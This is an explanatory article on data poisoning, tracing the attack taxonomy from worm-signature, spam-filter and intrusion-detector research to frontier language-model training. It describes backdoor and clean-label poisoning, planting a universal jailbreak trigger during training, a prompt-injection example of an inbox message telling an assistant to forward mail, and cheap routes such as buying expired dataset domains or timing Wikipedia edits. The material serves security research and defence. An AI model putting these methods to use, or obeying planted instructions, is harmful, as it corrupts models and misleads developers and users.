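# Data Poisoning of Learned Intrusion Detectors and Whether Its Attack Taxonomy Transfers to Frontier AI Training

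## How intrusion detectors and frontier language models are trained

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Security researchers started studying it in the mid-2000s, when spam filters and intrusion detectors (systems that monitor network traffic and raise an alarm when they detect a likely attack) had begun to learn from data. Detectors that learn from network traffic are exposed to poisoning because attackers send some of that traffic. Researchers later classified the possible attacks by the attacker's access, control of labels, goal and budget. Frontier language models, the most capable systems of the kind behind today's chatbots, learn from the public web, which is a far larger and more open source of data, and people concerned about their security have borrowed the older vocabulary. How well it fits depends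 on how the two kinds of system learn.

### From packets to an alarm

When a laptop connects to a server, the two may exchange thousands of packets. A monitoring tool, such as the widely used Zeek, summarizes the connection in a single record called a network flow. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) lists the fields its classifier takes from Zeek's logs: IP address and port, the number of packets and payload bytes in each direction, the protocol and service, a timestamp, the duration, and the state in which the connection ended. These fields do not include the content that the laptop and server sent each other.

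A single flow rarely looks suspicious, so the next step turns flows into features, the numbers a model learns from. In that study the features are mostly counts, grouped by time window, internal address and destination port, such as the number of connections that used each protocol or the number of distinct outside addresses one machine contacted. The laptop's connection only adds one to several of these counts. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) also uses aggregated Zeek features rather than packet contents. Other researchers compute features for each flow separately and describe it in more detail. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) uses a public dataset with over 80 features, including the flow's duration, the packets per second in each direction and the total time between packets on the return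 path.

Training depends on the kind of detector. A traffic classifier learns from examples labeled, for instance, benign or malicious. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020) write the training set as pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ holds the features and yᵢ is 0 for benign traffic and 1 for malicious. Training searches for a function f that minimizes the loss between its predictions f(xᵢ) and the labels. The classifier of Spelter and colleagues is a neural network with five hidden layers that outputs a probability for each class of traffic, with separate classes for botnets, password guessing and floods of junk requests.

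An anomaly detector does without the labels. It learns what normal traffic looks like and flags whatever departs from it. One old method, principal component analysis, finds the few directions in which normal traffic varies most and puts them in the columns of a matrix V. The detector rebuilds each new x from those directions alone, as VVᵀx, and measures what got lost:

error(x) = ‖x − VVᵀx‖

Compressing and reconstructing traffic that resembles the training data produces little error. Traffic that varies in an unfamiliar direction produces more, and the detector raises an alarm if the error exceeds a threshold τ. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, works the same way but uses curved surfaces instead of flat ones. Because this approach needs no examples of attacks, it can detect new ones. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning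 in Network Intrusion* (Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr, 2024) warns that it may also raise more false alarms, and that operators who see too many stop trusting the system. People must choose τ by judging whether missed attacks or false alarms do more harm.

Both kinds of detector become less accurate as network traffic and attacks change, a problem researchers call concept drift. When a firm adopts a new video-calling tool or half its staff start working from home, the traffic no longer matches what the anomaly detector learned as normal, so it raises many alarms about harmless video calls. The classifier becomes outdated because attackers change their tools while its labelled examples stay the same. Operators therefore retrain both on recent traffic. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) identifies this retraining as the weak point,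 because a developer can guard the original training set, but updates have to draw on whatever traffic the network has carried recently.

Some newer detectors learn continually and keep a replay buffer, a store of past examples that they revisit at each update to avoid forgetting what they learned earlier. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) explains that because the system treats the buffer as trusted data and reuses it at every update, a single corruption carries over into later updates.

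### From a web page to a chatbot

A crawler, a program that downloads web pages and follows their links, might fetch a page on which an amateur gardener explains how to treat tomato blight. The crawler may belong to the language model's developer or to Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes large snapshots of the web for anyone to use. The raw page also contains menus, adverts and cookie notices, which extraction software tries to remove while keeping the gardener's paragraphs.

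The developer then filters the crawled pages. Crude rules drop pages that are very short, repeat one line over and over, or are in a language the developer does not want. A small model may score how closely the text resembles writing the developer considers good. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, so if forty other sites have copied the gardener's advice, perhaps one version stays in. These steps remove much of the crawled text. Probably no one at the company ever reads the gardener's page.

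If the page survives, it joins books, computer code and scientific papers in a mixture whose proportions the developer has chosen, and software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This is the material for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model receives the beginning of a text, x₁ … xₜ₋₁, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on the page is

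−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

which is small when the model gave high probability to the words the gardener really wrote. The training software nudges the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the loss a little smaller, and moves on. A frontier model goes through trillions of tokens in this way. The gardener supplied a few hundred.

A pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that runs commands and uses other software. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program until its tests pass, and training makes the actions that earned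 a reward more likely. Post-training uses much less human-written text than pretraining, and its data and feedback come from different sources, including contractors, users, other models and automatic graders.

### What counts as poisoning

Attackers can target more than the training data in both pipelines, and the literature is inconsistent about which attacks count as poisoning. Alhajjar and colleagues distinguish poisoning from evasion by timing. Evasion targets a trained model when it makes decisions, while poisoning happens earlier and corrupts what the model learns from.

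Alatwi and Morisset summarise an experiment by Aiken and Scott-Hayward that is a clear example of evasion. The experiment varied a flood attack's packet rate, payload size and balance of traffic in the two directions. Small changes could reduce some classifiers' accuracy in detecting the flood from 100% to 0%, though the classifiers themselves stayed the same. As an example of poisoning, Alatwi and Morisset describe an attacker who takes over a few devices on a network and has them send malicious traffic, on which the detector then retrains. This retraining alters the detector, and the effect remains after the devices stop sending traffic.

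Two other problems in language models are easy to confuse with poisoning. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while it works. For example, an assistant summarising a user's inbox might read a message that tells it to forward the other messages to a stranger. The second problem arises in retrieval, such as when a chatbot searches the web to answer a question, finds a page of false medical advice and repeats it. Neither problem changes the model's weights, and deleting the message or page ends it. A rough test for poisoning is therefore whether the misbehaviour persists in a new conversation that doesn't include the suspect document.

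The same web page can affect a chatbot's answer when the chatbot looks it up, and can also become training data. Suppose somebody plants false advice on the gardener's site to mislead a model. If a chatbot looks up the page, the advice spoils its answer. If the crawler also collects the page and the filters let it through, the page becomes training data, and this is poisoning because the advice was planted to mislead a model. If the gardener had simply been wrong about blight, the page would be contamination, which means harmful or misleading material in the training data, whether or not anyone intended it.

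Papers define "poisoning" differently. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) treats poisoning and contamination as synonyms. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) attributes to the US standards institute NIST a definition that covers crafted samples in "training or inference data", which would include a false page that a chatbot only looks up. The narrower sense, limited to training data, is more useful for comparing the two fields, mainly because the remedies differ. An operator can delete a bad document in a minute, but undoing what a model has learned may mean training it again.

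### Learning what is ordinary

It is tempting to pair the language model with the traffic classifier, since both are usually large neural networks and both choose among a list of options. For pretraining, the anomaly detector is the closer relative. Each takes in a mass of mostly unlabelled data and learns its distribution, that is, which things are common in it and which are rare. Some anomaly detectors do this quite literally: they estimate a probability p(x) for each piece of traffic and raise an alarm when −log p(x) gets too high. Pretraining pushes down the same quantity, token by token. (Reconstruction error, as in principal component analysis, is a stand-in for it.)

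The similarity matters because neither system has an annotator whose mistakes a defender could look for. Whatever is in the training data counts as normal. *METANOIA* (2025), which studies a detector trained on computers' system logs rather than network traffic, states that if an attacker gets malicious activity into the training data, future attacks will go undetected. The counterpart for a language model would be a false or harmful passage that appears often enough to become a likely continuation.

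Unlike a simple anomaly detector, which applies one definition of normal to all its input, a language model predicts each token based on the text before it. It can learn that the same opening words lead to different text on a conspiracy forum than in an encyclopedia, so it can predict a false sentence in one setting without producing it in another.

The differences in output are larger. A detector gives traffic a score and compares it with a preset threshold, so it can make only two kinds of error, missing an attack or flagging harmless traffic. This makes an attacker's success easy to count. A language model produces paragraphs, or commands that an agent then carries out, and no threshold separates the good ones from the bad. To measure a poisoning attack on a language model, researchers must first decide what the bad behaviour is and how to recognise it.

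Intrusion detectors are usually retrained more often than frontier models. An operator may update a detector every week or every day, which gives an attacker many small chances to influence it and the operator many chances to correct it. Developers rarely pretrain a frontier model, because a run occupies a very large amount of computing power for weeks or months. An attacker who misses the crawl has to wait for the next one. Repeating a run is very expensive, so a developer who discovers the poison afterwards will probably try to correct the model's behaviour in post-training instead.

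The training data also differ. Alhajjar and colleagues observe that traffic features mix binary and continuous values, that they depend on one another, and that an attacker cannot change some of them. More packets generally mean more bytes, for example, and real machines have to send both. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* describes poisoning classifiers on this kind of data as "often remarkably difficult". Text has hardly any such constraints, since almost any string of words can appear on a web page.

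### How little of the detector research is about poisoning

Intrusion detection has the longer history, but it has produced fewer poisoning experiments than one might expect. Alatwi and Morisset searched five databases in September 2021, found 130 papers on attacks against learned network detectors and kept 61. About seven of those (12%) dealt with poisoning. The figure is probably somewhat low for the field as a whole, because their search and screening centred on deep neural networks and on adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to fool a model. That focus would tend to leave out poisoning studies of older statistical detectors.

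Newer reviews give the same impression but fewer figures. Saini and colleagues repeat a figure of 10%, apparently from an earlier analysis by Apruzzese and colleagues, and add that work on network intrusion makes up less than a tenth of all research on adversarial learning. *A Comprehensive Review* (2026) selected 50 of the 150 papers it screened from 2020 to 2025 and reports, without giving a percentage, that only a few of the techniques in them involve poisoning. Espindola, Santin and Casimiro (2026), whose survey *Understanding the Adversary* covers 94 studies from 2022 to 2025, call the field's evaluation methods "evasion-centric". As recently as 2026, *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* presented itself as the first unified test of four poisoning techniques across three datasets of traffic from internet-connected devices.

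Many researchers doubt that data poisoning threatens intrusion detectors. *SoK* (2023), a survey of realistic attacks on detectors, argues that developers usually build these systems in secure environments from thoroughly verified traffic, so outsiders cannot interfere with training. This argument is reasonable for a detector that learns once from a curated dataset. It is much weaker for one that keeps learning from live traffic, where anyone who can send packets has some influence on the next update, and it hardly applies to a language model that learns from the open web.

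The age of the data is another weakness. In Alatwi and Morisset's sample of evasion and poisoning studies, 27% used NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of a 1999 dataset, and another 8% used the original. Saini and colleagues report that more than three quarters of the original's records are duplicates. A poisoning rate, the share of training examples an attacker has to spoil, means something different when most of the other examples are copies of one another.

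## The poisoning taxonomy and what it would mean for it to transfer

Poisoning experiments on security systems may be few, but they predate those on images or chatbots, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. In the mid-2000s, researchers were building programs to write signatures for worms. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and a signature is a rule that a firewall uses to block traffic. One such program, Polygraph, took in a pool of suspicious network flows and a pool of innocuous ones. In its simplest mode, it built the signature from the byte strings that every suspicious flow contained.

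### Worms and spam

This design is weak because the worm's author writes the suspicious flows. Newsome, Karp and Song exploited this in *Paragraph* (2006) with an attack they named the red herring. Early copies of the worm carry extra strings that it does not need. Polygraph finds them in every sample and puts them in the signature, so a later copy that lacks any one of them gets through.

In one version, each of α extra strings turns up in any given copy with probability p. After Polygraph has seen s copies, about αpˢ of the strings have appeared in all of them and become part of the signature. The signature catches a new copy only if that copy contains every one of these strings, so the share of copies it misses is about

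F(s) = 1 − p^(αpˢ)

With 400 strings and p = 0.995, the signature still misses about 70% of the worm's copies after 100 samples. Newsome and colleagues also simulated a worm spreading among a million vulnerable machines, and assumed in Polygraph's favor that it could distribute each new signature instantly. Polygraph stopped the plain worm after 4,990 infections, but a version that dropped its extra strings one at a time infected 330,000 machines.

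Every training sample in this attack is correctly labeled, because everything in the suspicious pool really is a worm. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) describes an attack that adds mislabeled samples instead. The worm sends harmless decoy flows along with each copy of itself, and the software that collects suspicious traffic files both as worms. Polygraph's designers had reported that it could cope with a suspicious pool that was 80% noise, but tolerance for accidental noise is evidently a poor guide to tolerance for deliberate noise. With one decoy per copy, which makes the pool 50% noise, the attack defeated all three of Polygraph's signature types in 44% of runs using one set of strings and 20% using another. With two decoys per copy, those rates rose to 62% and 85%, respectively.

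The two attacks also call for different remedies. Newsome and colleagues point out that identifying worm flows more reliably would keep the decoys out, but their own attack works even if the identification is perfect.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter on everyone's incoming mail, and that the attacker's messages are correctly labelled as spam. In their dictionary attack, the messages contain tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to hide legitimate mail. Attack messages amounting to about 1% of the training data (101 messages for a training set of 10,000) made the filter useless to most users.

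That 1% understates how much text the attacker sent, because the attack messages were very long. At 2% of messages, the attack mail held between six and seven times as many tokens as all the original mail. A poisoning rate can be small or large depending on whether one counts messages or tokens, and the same ambiguity affects language models, whose developers count tokens.

Nelson and colleagues' other attack, the focused attack, aims to block one particular message, such as a rival's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words likely to appear in the bid. An attacker who knew the wording well could keep the message out of the inbox 90% of the time.

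### Three axes

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed a way to classify such attacks, using an intrusion detector as its running example. It appeared in March of that year, before both worm papers, and Newsome and colleagues describe it as independent and concurrent work. An extended version, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), classified the published worm and spam attacks along three axes.

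Influence distinguishes causative attacks, which affect learning through control over training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and exploit mistakes the model already makes. Poisoning is causative, while evasion and probing a detector to find out what it lets through are exploratory.

The security violation is the kind of error the attacker wants to cause. An integrity attack causes false negatives, which let harmful input past the system. An availability attack denies service, usually by causing false positives that block harmless input.

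Specificity is about how many inputs the attacker cares about. A targeted attack concerns one particular input or a small set, and an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class. Barreno and colleagues stress that this is a spectrum. The three axes together give eight classes, and the causative half looks like this:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | A detector learns to pass one chosen intrusion | A spam filter learns to hide a rival's bid |
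| Indiscriminate | A detector learns to pass some intrusion, and any will do | A spam filter learns to hide most legitimate mail |

The red herring attack is causative, because the padded copies become training data, and it violates integrity, because the detector misses later copies. Its specificity depends on the plans of the worm's author. The attack is targeted if the author has one worm to release, and closer to indiscriminate if the author has many variants and needs only one to succeed. The 2010 paper lists the attack as both targeted and indiscriminate.

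The axes also have a role in a small formal game. The defender chooses a learning procedure H. The attacker chooses a procedure A_T, which shapes the training data X, and a procedure A_E, which shapes the inputs that the model will meet later. Training produces f = H(X), and the defender then pays

Σ C(x, f(x), y)

summed over the later inputs, where C is the cost of giving the answer f(x) to an input x whose true label is y. In an exploratory attack, the attacker has only A_E. The other axes determine the shape of C. An integrity attack puts the high costs on false negatives and an availability attack puts them on false positives. A targeted attack concentrates the cost on a few inputs, and an indiscriminate one spreads it out.

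An attack's class should therefore indicate something about what each side stands to lose and which defences are worth trying. The 2006 paper already matched defences to classes. It proposed regularization, a penalty on complicated models, against all causative attacks. Against the targeted ones, it also proposed randomizing where the detector draws its boundary, because a targeted attacker has to push that boundary past a particular point. Barreno and colleagues called these ideas speculative.

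The taxonomy was never fully consistent or complete. In 2006 an availability attack meant one that caused so many false positives and false negatives that the system became unusable, but by 2010 the term mostly referred to false positives. The correlated outlier attack, described by Newsome and colleagues, forces the operator to choose between blocking some legitimate traffic and missing every copy of the worm. Barreno and colleagues classify it as an availability attack, but the operator's choice of threshold determines which kind of violation results. The 2010 paper analyzes only systems that label inputs as harmful or benign, leaving systems with more classes or numerical outputs to future work.

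### What other fields added

The taxonomy that people now apply to language models is a composite, and some of its best-known parts are missing from those axes. Barreno and colleagues treat control of labels and the attacker's share of the data as limits on the attacker's capabilities rather than as axes. They note that a defender who carefully labels the training data by hand can sometimes assume that attackers do not choose the labels. They also cite a theorem that Kearns and Li published in 1993, which shows that, in general, an attacker who controls a fraction β of the training examples can prevent a learner from reliably getting its error rate down to ε once β ≥ ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 5%, that threshold is about 4.8% of the examples.

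Poisoning research was slow to move beyond security applications. In 2012, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* described earlier studies as covering only simple anomaly detection methods. That overlooks the work on spam filters but is roughly right about how narrow the field was. Two of the categories that matter most today then came from work on image classification.

In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example carries the label an honest annotator would give it. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) credits the term to a 2018 paper by Shafahi and colleagues. The idea is older, since the padded worms of 2006 and the SpamBayes messages of 2008 all had correct labels. The decoy flows amount to a dirty-label attack in which the attacker tricks the labelling software instead of controlling it.

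A backdoor attack makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the first one to 2017. Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the class they had chosen. Other researchers applied the method to malware classifiers, and *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* applied clean-label backdoors, which leave the training labels unchanged, to network traffic classifiers.

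A backdoor fits into the 2010 game because the attacker chooses both A_T and A_E, and so can put the trigger in both the training data and later inputs. But no axis of the taxonomy distinguishes backdoors from other attacks. The red herring attack is something like a backdoor in reverse, since the worm evades detection when a feature is absent.

### How NIST sorts poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues use one taxonomy for predictive AI, which includes detectors and other classifiers, and another for generative AI. For predictive systems they describe four kinds of poisoning. Availability poisoning typically makes the model worse on all inputs. Targeted poisoning changes its answer on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning does so on inputs with a trigger. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model's parameters. The taxonomy lists clean-label attacks separately and includes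 a "label limit" among the attacker's capabilities for cases where somebody else assigns the labels. In malware detection, for example, attackers can submit files to a shared threat-intelligence service, but antivirus software labels them.

Even for detectors, NIST's scheme differs from the older one by Barreno and colleagues, which kept availability and specificity on separate axes. In the older scheme, the focused attack on SpamBayes could be both targeted and an availability attack. NIST's scheme has no obvious place for that combination, because it links availability poisoning with general damage and treats attacks on a few inputs as integrity violations. The meaning of integrity has also widened from false negatives to any output that serves the attacker's objective instead of the system's.

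The generative taxonomy changes more. It drops the clean-label entries and the label limit, probably because pretraining text has no separate labels for an attacker to control. It keeps availability and integrity, and it adds backdoor poisoning to the privacy threats, which for predictive AI are mostly attacks on finished models.

Attackers also have a new goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the restrictions a system's owner has placed on its use. Poisoning can serve this goal by planting a phrase that works as a universal jailbreak, so anyone who types it gets answers the model would otherwise refuse to give. Intrusion detection has no real counterpart, since a detector has no dangerous abilities that its owner wants to withhold from users.

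The list of capabilities gains resource control, the power to change documents or web pages that a model reads while it is running, which attackers use for prompt injection. Data poisoning moves under supply-chain attacks, next to tampered models that a developer might download from a third party. This makes sense because a company that trains on the web depends on strangers for its data much as it does for software libraries, whereas the operator of a detector usually gathers traffic from its own network.

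Vassilev and colleagues state that defences for generative AI "largely overlap" with those for predictive AI. They add one suited to web data, in which the publisher of a dataset issues cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of each file, so that a developer can check that a page has not changed since it was listed. They also warn that finding poison in a very large corpus may be hard. Some of the overlap looks theoretical. One defence they list for predictive systems is to train several models and let them vote, which is affordable for a detector but hardly so for a frontier model.

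### New terms for language models

Fendley and colleagues reviewed the published poisoning attacks on language models and concluded that terms from classification do not fully fit systems that write text. Researchers used to report a poisoned classifier's clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs it still gets right. A summary or a poem has no single right answer, so they replace clean accuracy with clean performance, which may require several measures.

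Fendley and colleagues also replace the terms "targeted" and "untargeted". They describe a targeted attack on a classifier as one that aims for a specific label, and an untargeted attack as one that succeeds with any wrong label. Neither description suits an attacker who wants a chatbot to insult people. They instead separate concrete tasks, such as making the model insert a fixed word, from meta-tasks, in which the output must have a more general property. A function φ scores each output between 0 and 1 for that property, such as whether the text contains an insult. They divide triggers in the same way. A concrete trigger is a fixed change to the text, such as an added word, while a meta-trigger may be a style of sentence.

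The word "targeted" already had two meanings before anyone poisoned a chatbot. For Barreno and colleagues it described which inputs the attacker cares about, while in the literature that Fendley and colleagues describe it concerns which wrong answer the attacker wants. An attack meant to get one particular message misclassified in any way is targeted only in the first sense, and an attack meant to give every input the same label is targeted only in the second. Comparing success rates across papers without checking which sense they use is likely to mislead.

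The review keeps some of the older terms. A clean-label attack is still one in which a human would judge the poisoned examples to be correctly labelled. Fendley and colleagues also measure persistence, which is how well the poison's effect holds up under further fine-tuning, defences or a change of task. Persistence matters more for a language model than for a simple classifier because a language model is trained in several stages.

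*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) classifies poisoning by those stages. It separates poisoning of pretraining, instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good answers) and preference learning. It also covers attacks that come after the developer's own training, on fine-tuning by customers, examples placed in a prompt, and the databases that retrieval systems and agents consult. The last two fall outside poisoning in the narrow sense.

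The old axes leave out the training stage, which determines what a training example looks like, who supplies it and how much training comes afterwards. He et al. also use the stage to question much of the existing research. In most of the studies they list, the attacker can alter part of the data at some stage and has no access to the model. They consider this assumption poorly justified because developers clean web data and supervise the collection of post-training data. They add that later stages may dilute any poison that gets in.

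Their point about supervised data is reasonable. It is weaker for pretraining, where filters make a planted page less likely to survive but don't stop people from publishing one. Both doubts concern how likely an attack is to work, and a category can be clear even if few attackers succeed at what it describes.

He and colleagues also want developers to use poisoning techniques. A developer might, for example, plant a hidden trigger that helps prove ownership of a model, or train in a backdoor that makes the model respond safely to malicious prompts. The word "attacker" would then no longer fit everyone who plants data to change a model's behaviour.

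### Three tests of transfer

A category can keep its name without transferring from intrusion detection to language models. "Availability", for example, has stayed in use since 2006, but its meaning has changed several times. Three tests of transfer are stricter than continued use of the name.

A category passes the definition test if it applies without being redefined. "Causative" passes easily because both kinds of system learn from data that an attacker may influence. "Integrity" in its 2010 sense fails because it refers to false negatives. A false negative requires a harmful input that the system should have flagged, but a chatbot that has learned to give bad medical advice may be answering an innocent question. NIST widened the definition, which may well be right, but results about false negatives do not automatically apply to the wider category.

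To pass the difficulty test, an attack's category should help a defender estimate how much data, access or knowledge the attacker needs. Vassilev and colleagues report, for example, that clean-label backdoors typically take more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels. If correct-looking examples work just as well as false ones in some stage of language-model training, "clean" still describes the attack at that stage but no longer predicts that it will take more poisoned examples.

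A category passes the defence test if it still leads a defender to the right countermeasure. For example, Nelson and colleagues' defence for spam filters, Reject On Negative Impact, trains small versions of the filter with and without each new message and discards messages that make the filter noticeably worse. In preliminary experiments it caught every dictionary-attack message and discarded no ordinary spam. It could not pick out the focused-attack messages, because they harmed a future email that was not among the messages used for checking. Knowing that an attack on a spam filter is "targeted" therefore tells the defender that checks on overall accuracy may miss it. The category transfers in this respect if benchmarks may also miss targeted attacks on a language model.

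A category can pass one of these tests and fail another. For instance, "backdoor" could keep its exact definition while the defences that work on image classifiers are useless on text. The tests also shouldn't require a perfect fit. Barreno and colleagues had to list several published attacks as both targeted and indiscriminate, so a category that blurs a little on language models may fit no worse there than it did in worm detection.

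## How an attacker's data gets into a training set

An attacker could poison Polygraph or SpamBayes without breaking in, by releasing a worm or sending an email that the system then collected as training data. Such an attacker has append access, meaning they can add to what the system will collect but cannot change what it has already stored. An attacker with write access can delete, edit or replace stored examples.

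Suppose the stored training set D holds n examples and the attacker can make k changes. With write access, the attacker can turn D into any set that k insertions, deletions and edits can reach. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) distinguishes six versions of this power, depending on which operations the attacker may use, and points out that deleting k examples while inserting k others is equivalent to editing k. Append access leaves only insertion. The model then trains on

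D ∪ P, with |P| ≤ k

where P holds the poisoned examples and every honest example is still in place. So an attacker with append access has to outweigh the honest data, or else teach the model something on which the honest data is silent. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) treats insertion as the normal case, because changing existing data would mean breaching the defender's database.

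Even insertion is rarely certain. If an attacker offers m items and each has probability q of reaching the training set, about qm of them get in. For content placed on the web, q is the inclusion probability. The attacker usually can't inspect the training set D either. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) compares attackers who choose their poison after inspecting the training set with those who must choose it without seeing the set, and proves a gap between the two. Someone who sends packets to a company or posts on a website is much closer to the second kind.

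### Sending traffic to a detector

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, rated five powers that researchers assume attackers have: access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the trained model, feedback from the detector, and the ability to manipulate data, either as real traffic or only as the feature values computed from it. They assume that the attacker already controls at least one machine inside the network. They consider attacks most realistic when the attacker alters real traffic, can guess some of the features, gets no feedback and has no access to the training data.

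Poisoning has little place in this ranking, for much the same reason that *SoK* gave, which is that outsiders rarely have access to the training data. Breaking into a vendor that sells detectors would expose every customer at once, but Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely. They accept that an attacker inside a network whose detector retrains on recent traffic gains some "indirect" write access, which is append access in the sense used here. But they dismiss poisoning by this route as unfeasible, because an attacker who cannot read the training set cannot tell whether the detector learned from the malicious traffic.

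That last step seems too strong. An attacker who doesn't know whether a sample got in can't be sure the attack will work, but can keep trying. If only a fifth of the planted traffic reaches the training set, sending five times as much makes up the difference, though it also gives the operator five times as much to notice. The objection is stronger against attacks that need precise control over the final mixture of data.

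Among the studies that Apruzzese and colleagues tabulated up to March 2021, only four entries are poisoning attacks. All four change feature values rather than traffic, and three let the attacker read the training data as well as add to it. In one of them, by Li and colleagues, the attacker inserts new samples without altering old ones and cuts detectors' accuracy from over 95% to nearly 50%. Apruzzese and colleagues call this scenario unrealistic because the attacker sees the whole training set.

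*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* assumes a weaker attacker, who can insert traffic but cannot modify or remove what is already there. Each data point in that study summarizes all the connections between an internal machine and one destination port in a 30-second window. Suppose a machine makes 12 connections in the window, the longest lasting eight seconds. An attacker on that machine can add three more to bring the count to 15, or add a longer one to raise the maximum duration, but cannot lower the count or shorten the longest connection. Counts, totals and maxima can only go up, and minima can only go down, so the attacker cannot produce some combinations of features.

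The inserted traffic must also be traffic that a network could carry. A TCP packet cannot exceed 64 kilobytes, and certain services run only over certain protocols. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) gives the example of a machine that acknowledges a packet before receiving it, which breaks the protocol. Researchers who edit feature values directly can break such rules without noticing. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) checked the output of seven standard attack algorithms and found that up to 80.3% of the examples were invalid. Removing those examples reduced the measured damage by between 52% and almost 100% for most of the algorithms. These were evasion attacks on the old NSL-KDD dataset, so the percentages don't apply to poisoning, but a poisoning experiment that edits feature values could produce invalid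 traffic in the same way.

An attacker who knows which feature values it needs still has to find traffic that produces them. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes this as a serious barrier, partly because of side-effect features, which change only because the attacker had to change something else. For example, malware can make a flow last longer by pausing between packets, but the pauses also lower the number of packets per second and lengthen the gaps between them, and a detector may use all three features. The attacker can also add pauses to only one side of the conversation, since it can alter only the packets its own machines send.

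*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarizes four requirements that Pierazzi and colleagues set for attacks on real objects: the attacker must be able to make the change, the object must keep its meaning, the change must survive preprocessing, and the result must look plausible. Poisoning relaxes the requirement to keep the object's meaning, because traffic sent only to mislead the next round of training can be harmless, while disguised traffic used for evasion must still carry out an attack.

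### Expired domains and timed edits

Text is free of nearly all these constraints, so the harder part for an attacker is getting it collected. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a very large literature assumes an attacker can modify the training data, and they found two ways to do so.

Large image datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses with captions. The maintainers don't distribute the pictures, for reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, so everyone who trains on the dataset has to download them. Some of the domains later expire, and whoever buys one can serve different pictures at the listed addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the later downloader see different things. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M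 (about 41,000 pictures) or of a similar dataset, COYO-700M (about 75,000 pictures), for $60 a year. With $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or at least 0.10% of COYO-700M. COYO-700M was already this exposed on the day of its release because collecting it had taken nearly a year.

To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, answering them only with error messages. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) replaced. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

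Buying a domain comes closer to write access than most outside attacks do, because the buyer replaces items that the dataset already lists. As with append access, though, copies that people downloaded earlier stay clean. The buyer also cannot change the captions. Text corpora built from Common Crawl are less exposed because Common Crawl stores the pages it fetches, so a new domain owner can influence only later crawls.

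The second route concerns text from Wikipedia, which asks developers to download its regular snapshots instead of crawling the live site. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if a snapshot copies the article before they do, it keeps the false version permanently. The snapshots ran on a published schedule and copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could have timed an edit to appear just before an article was copied. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from 18 months of past edits and reversions that malicious edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias tend to be easier targets because their snapshots take less time and are easier to predict.

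An attacker is unlikely to reach these shares, because the estimates don't account for account blocks or limits on the rate of editing. Carlini and colleagues say that poisoning on such a scale will probably never happen. They also searched LAION-400M and a smaller dataset for real attacks of the first kind, and the worst they found was a domain squatter serving adverts.

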